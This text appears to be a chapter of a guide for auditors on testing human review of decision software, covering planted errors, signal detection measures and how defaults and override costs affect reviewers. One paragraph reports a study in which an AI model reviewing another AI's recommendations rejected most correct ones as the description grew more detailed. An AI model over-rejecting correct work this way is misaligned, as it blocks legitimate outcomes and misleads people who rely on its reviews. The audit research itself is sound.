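Reviewers can also disagree with an output without overriding it. The experts changed their own ratings in 21 per cent of the planted cases and 17 per cent of the cases where the AI was about right. Because their own rating stood unless they changed it, they could ignore a bad AI score by doing nothing. In most of the systems discussed so far, the software's output stands by default, so a reviewer who notices an error and does nothing lets it through. An auditor should therefore record both what reviewers think of a planted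 output and what they decide.

### How many errors to plant

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough to keep the average catch rate below 90 per cent.

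A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues cite recommended values of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 projections and reaching 0.9 nearly 390, according to the formula that fitted their data.

X-ray screeners see enough bags to make these numbers practical. A caseworker who decides 50 cases a day, 3 per cent of them with planted errors, would need 67 working days to see 100 errors and more than a working year to see 390. Most offices can therefore use planted errors to judge their review process as a whole, but not to rank individual staff. If 100 planted errors are spread over many reviewers, the office-wide catch rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points either way. Using 400 reduces that to about 5 points.

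The airport data also show that planted items can measure performance on real ones. Screeners' scores on planted items predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An office could check its own planted errors similarly, by comparing the results with the real errors experts find in a random sample.

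### What changes when reviewers expect a test

Staff should know that they will be tested, even if not when, because they would resent discovering a secret test. But knowing this can change how they work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall, but didn't reduce their tendency to miss targets more often when targets were rare.

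Planted targets helped people find rare targets in experiments by Becker and colleagues. In one, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The researchers added displays that always contained a target, which was the same letter four times out of five. In the other displays, students found this letter 79 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without the planted displays. For the letter planted less often, the rise from 67 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Even students who weren't told which displays were planted got better at finding the letter planted more often.

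An office that plants errors will thus probably catch more of its real ones, at least those that resemble the planted ones, which is a reason to keep planting them. The measured catch rate therefore overstates how well the same reviewers do without the test, and planting only wrong dates may teach staff to look mainly at dates. Students looking for letters are very different from caseworkers reading files, so an auditor should measure the effect on site, for example by planting errors in 1 per cent of cases in some weeks and 4 per cent in others.

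Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 34 per cent unrealistic in some way, such as a gun shown on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65 per cent for projections onto loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent for those onto bags. A screener who learns to spot badly placed images will score well without getting better at finding weapons. Office auditors can reduce this problem by planting mistakes the software has actually made.

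### Telling ability from caution

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the rate at which reviewers override correct outputs. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some cabin-baggage screeners almost never raised an alarm when there was no projected item, while one did so for 19 per cent of bags. A screener who stops every fifth bag will find more weapons than an equally skilled colleague who rarely stops any. These cabin-baggage alarms also include correct ones, because a screener may have found a real prohibited item. The system for checked baggage avoided this problem by using complete stored images, half of them of harmless bags. An auditor can likewise mix planted errors with outputs that experts have confirmed as correct.

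Signal detection theory combines the two rates. The sensitivity *d*′, calculated earlier for the students who judged writing suggestions, measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold *c* measures how much doubt they need before they override. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, *F* is the share of right ones, and *z* gives a share's position on the normal curve (−0.84 for 20 per cent and −2.05 for 2 per cent), then

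*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

At a threshold of zero, reviewers miss wrong outputs as often as they override right ones, and the higher the threshold, the more reluctant they are to override.

In an invented example, an auditor gives an office 1,000 outputs to review, 50 of them wrong. The office then redesigns its screen so that overriding an output is as easy as accepting it, and the auditor repeats the test with similar cases.

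| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 10 of 50 (20%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Right outputs that reviewers override | 19 of 950 (2%) | 107 of 950 (11.3%) |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity *d*′ | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Threshold *c* | 1.45 | 0.61 |

The catch rate has risen from 20 to 50 per cent only because the reviewers now override outputs when they are less sure of an error. They are no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. They catch 15 more errors but also override 88 more right outputs, which is about six right outputs overridden for every extra error caught.

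Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The next table gives total harm in units of one needless override, assuming that an override always fixes a wrong output and always spoils a right one.

| | A missed error is equally harmful | 4 times as harmful | 10 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept everything | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Before the redesign | 59 | 179 | 419 |
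| After the redesign | 132 | 207 | 357 |

Each arrangement does best in one column. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the office would do better without review. Auditors often leave out the comparison with no review. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of human oversight should check whether reviewers do better than people who simply defer to the AI.

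The fall in the threshold is far too large to be chance, but with only 50 wrong outputs in each test, sensitivity could have risen or fallen by more than half a point without the auditor being able to tell. The formulas also fail if reviewers override none or all of the outputs of one kind, because *z* is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of overrides and one case to the total.

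*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used these measures, with such a correction, to test five AI models as reviewers of another AI's recommendations. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the planted errors, with or without a description of the steps the other AI had supposedly taken. But as this description became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Judged by its catch rate alone, that model would have looked like an excellent reviewer. The other models varied a lot, and two hardly reacted to the description.

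People's thresholds can change too. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ clearly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone.

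The lower threshold means the recommendations changed which mistakes people made, which the accuracy figures would not have shown. It doesn't mean that people overrode the AI more, because a hit in this experiment meant finding a theme. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but about the same threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

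In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection to AI oversight, treating both inaccurate and unfair outputs as signals a reviewer has to detect. Unfair outputs are harder to test for because people can disagree about which outputs are unfair. The auditor would have to choose and state a definition of fairness before calculating *H* and *F*.

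### Finding out what holds reviewers back

Reviewers may need a lot of doubt before they override the software because the form is long, because they trust the software, or because they know that it is rarely wrong. The threshold alone doesn't show which reason applies, so an auditor has to compare similar cases that differ in only one of these respects.

Where a recommendation already changes at a fixed score, an auditor can compare cases on either side of the cut-off, as the Kentucky bail study did. The same method can show the effect of making overrides more work if staff must give a written reason only from a certain score upwards and nothing else changes at that score. In Allegheny County, the default and the approval requirement applied to the same scores, so this comparison couldn't separate their effects.

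Cut-off comparisons need no experiment, but they apply only to cases close to the cut-off. They also fail if staff can influence the score, as the Polish clerks could through the answers they entered. An unusual number of cases just on one side of the cut-off may mean that staff are doing this.

Random assignment gives stronger evidence. The auditor can hide the software's output in some cases, as Benk and Miller did for the people who worked alone, and compare the final decisions. This measures the software's whole influence, including whatever reviewers learn from it. It also shows how well reviewers manage without the software, which matters if they may be losing skills. But a reviewer who only occasionally works alone may do worse than one who always does, and hiding the output could harm people if the software is much better than its reviewers. The office can limit the risk of harm by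 recording the reviewer's first decision, then showing the output before anything takes effect.

To isolate the effect of the default, the auditor shows the recommendation in every case but pre-fills the answer in only half. A blank field takes reviewers a little more work, so any difference between the two halves may partly reflect the extra attention. Pre-selecting the opposite answer would be a stronger test, but the office would be steering some people towards a result it believes is wrong, so this is acceptable only with the same safeguards as for planted errors.

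Removing the extra steps needed to override is the best test of whether reviewers accept the software's recommendations because they trust it or because overriding is harder. For a random half of the reviewers, the office removes the reason box, the extra screens and the message to the supervisor, so that overriding takes no more steps than accepting. Both halves see the same recommendations and evidence, and have the same grounds for trusting the software. If the reviewers without the extra steps override more, those steps were holding the others back. If they don't, they may trust the software, not be looking at the cases, or still fear blame for an override that goes wrong.

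The office could also equalise the steps by requiring a reason for accepting, but this wouldn't isolate the effect of effort, because writing reasons may also change how people judge the outputs, as it seems to have done in Tao and colleagues' experiment. Removing steps from objecting avoids this problem. The auditor should assign each reviewer to one version for several weeks rather than switch versions from case to case, because people who have stopped checking need time to learn that objecting has become easier.

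A benefits office could combine these tests. The following figures are invented and concern similar claims, all of which the software would refuse.

| What reviewers see | Claims they refuse |
|---|---|
| No output | 60% |
| Recommendation, blank answer field, equal steps | 70% |
| Recommendation, refusal already selected, equal steps | 73% |
| Recommendation, refusal already selected, extra steps to override | 78% |

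The software raises refusals by 18 percentage points. Of these, 10 come from showing the recommendation, 3 from preselecting the answer and 5 from making the recommendation harder to override. An auditor who had only the log would see that reviewers followed 78 per cent of the recommendations, but wouldn't know that they would have refused most of those claims anyway.

The 10 points may still combine two effects, because a recommendation can persuade reviewers and also protect them from blame. The split could also differ if the office introduced the features in another order. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly 1,200 claims in each group, and a 3-point difference takes about 3,500. The test needs even more claims if the office assigns reviewers, rather than individual claims, to groups, because one reviewer's decisions tend to be similar. A small office would have to run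 the test for a long time or join with others that use the same software.

These tests don't show whether the extra refusals are right. To find out, the auditor has to plant errors or have experts re-decide a sample of the claims. If equal steps lead reviewers to override more outputs but *d*′ stays the same, the office faces the trade-off in the earlier example. If *d*′ rises, reviewers are probably checking more carefully because overriding is easier.

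### What an outside auditor needs

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares tests of this sort with checklists. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have had training, but neither proves that staff catch errors. Experiments can provide that evidence, but they need specialists, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it isn't clear how often to repeat them after the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. To check whether overriding the software takes more effort than accepting its output, the auditor could start by counting the steps for each and reading the existing logs, and run an experiment only if the step counts differ and reviewers rarely object.

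The stronger tests also require more access.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Does it separate cost from trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every output as the reviewer saw it, including those that took effect automatically, with the final decision, the times, the documents opened and a code for each reviewer | No |
| Planted errors | Control over what the screen shows, a block on any consequences, and experts who confirm the right answers | No |
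| Cut-off comparison | Exact scores, and the dates of all changes to rules and screens | Only if nothing but the cost of overriding changes at the cut-off |
| Hidden output or changed default | Random assignment, and a stored output for every case, including those where the reviewer doesn't see it | No |
| Equal steps | The ability to change forms and notifications for randomly chosen reviewers | Yes, apart from blame for overrides that go wrong |

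An office that buys its software often can't change the forms or export complete logs without the vendor's help, so the purchase contract should guarantee that it can do both. An auditor with no cooperation can only use public documents and whatever a court or regulator obtains.

The auditor, not the office's managers, should choose the planted errors and the test dates, because a manager who knows them could warn the staff. Managers should also receive results only for the office as a whole. If managers could see who missed a planted error, reviewers might protect themselves by overriding anything slightly odd, and the test would increase the needless overrides it was supposed to measure.
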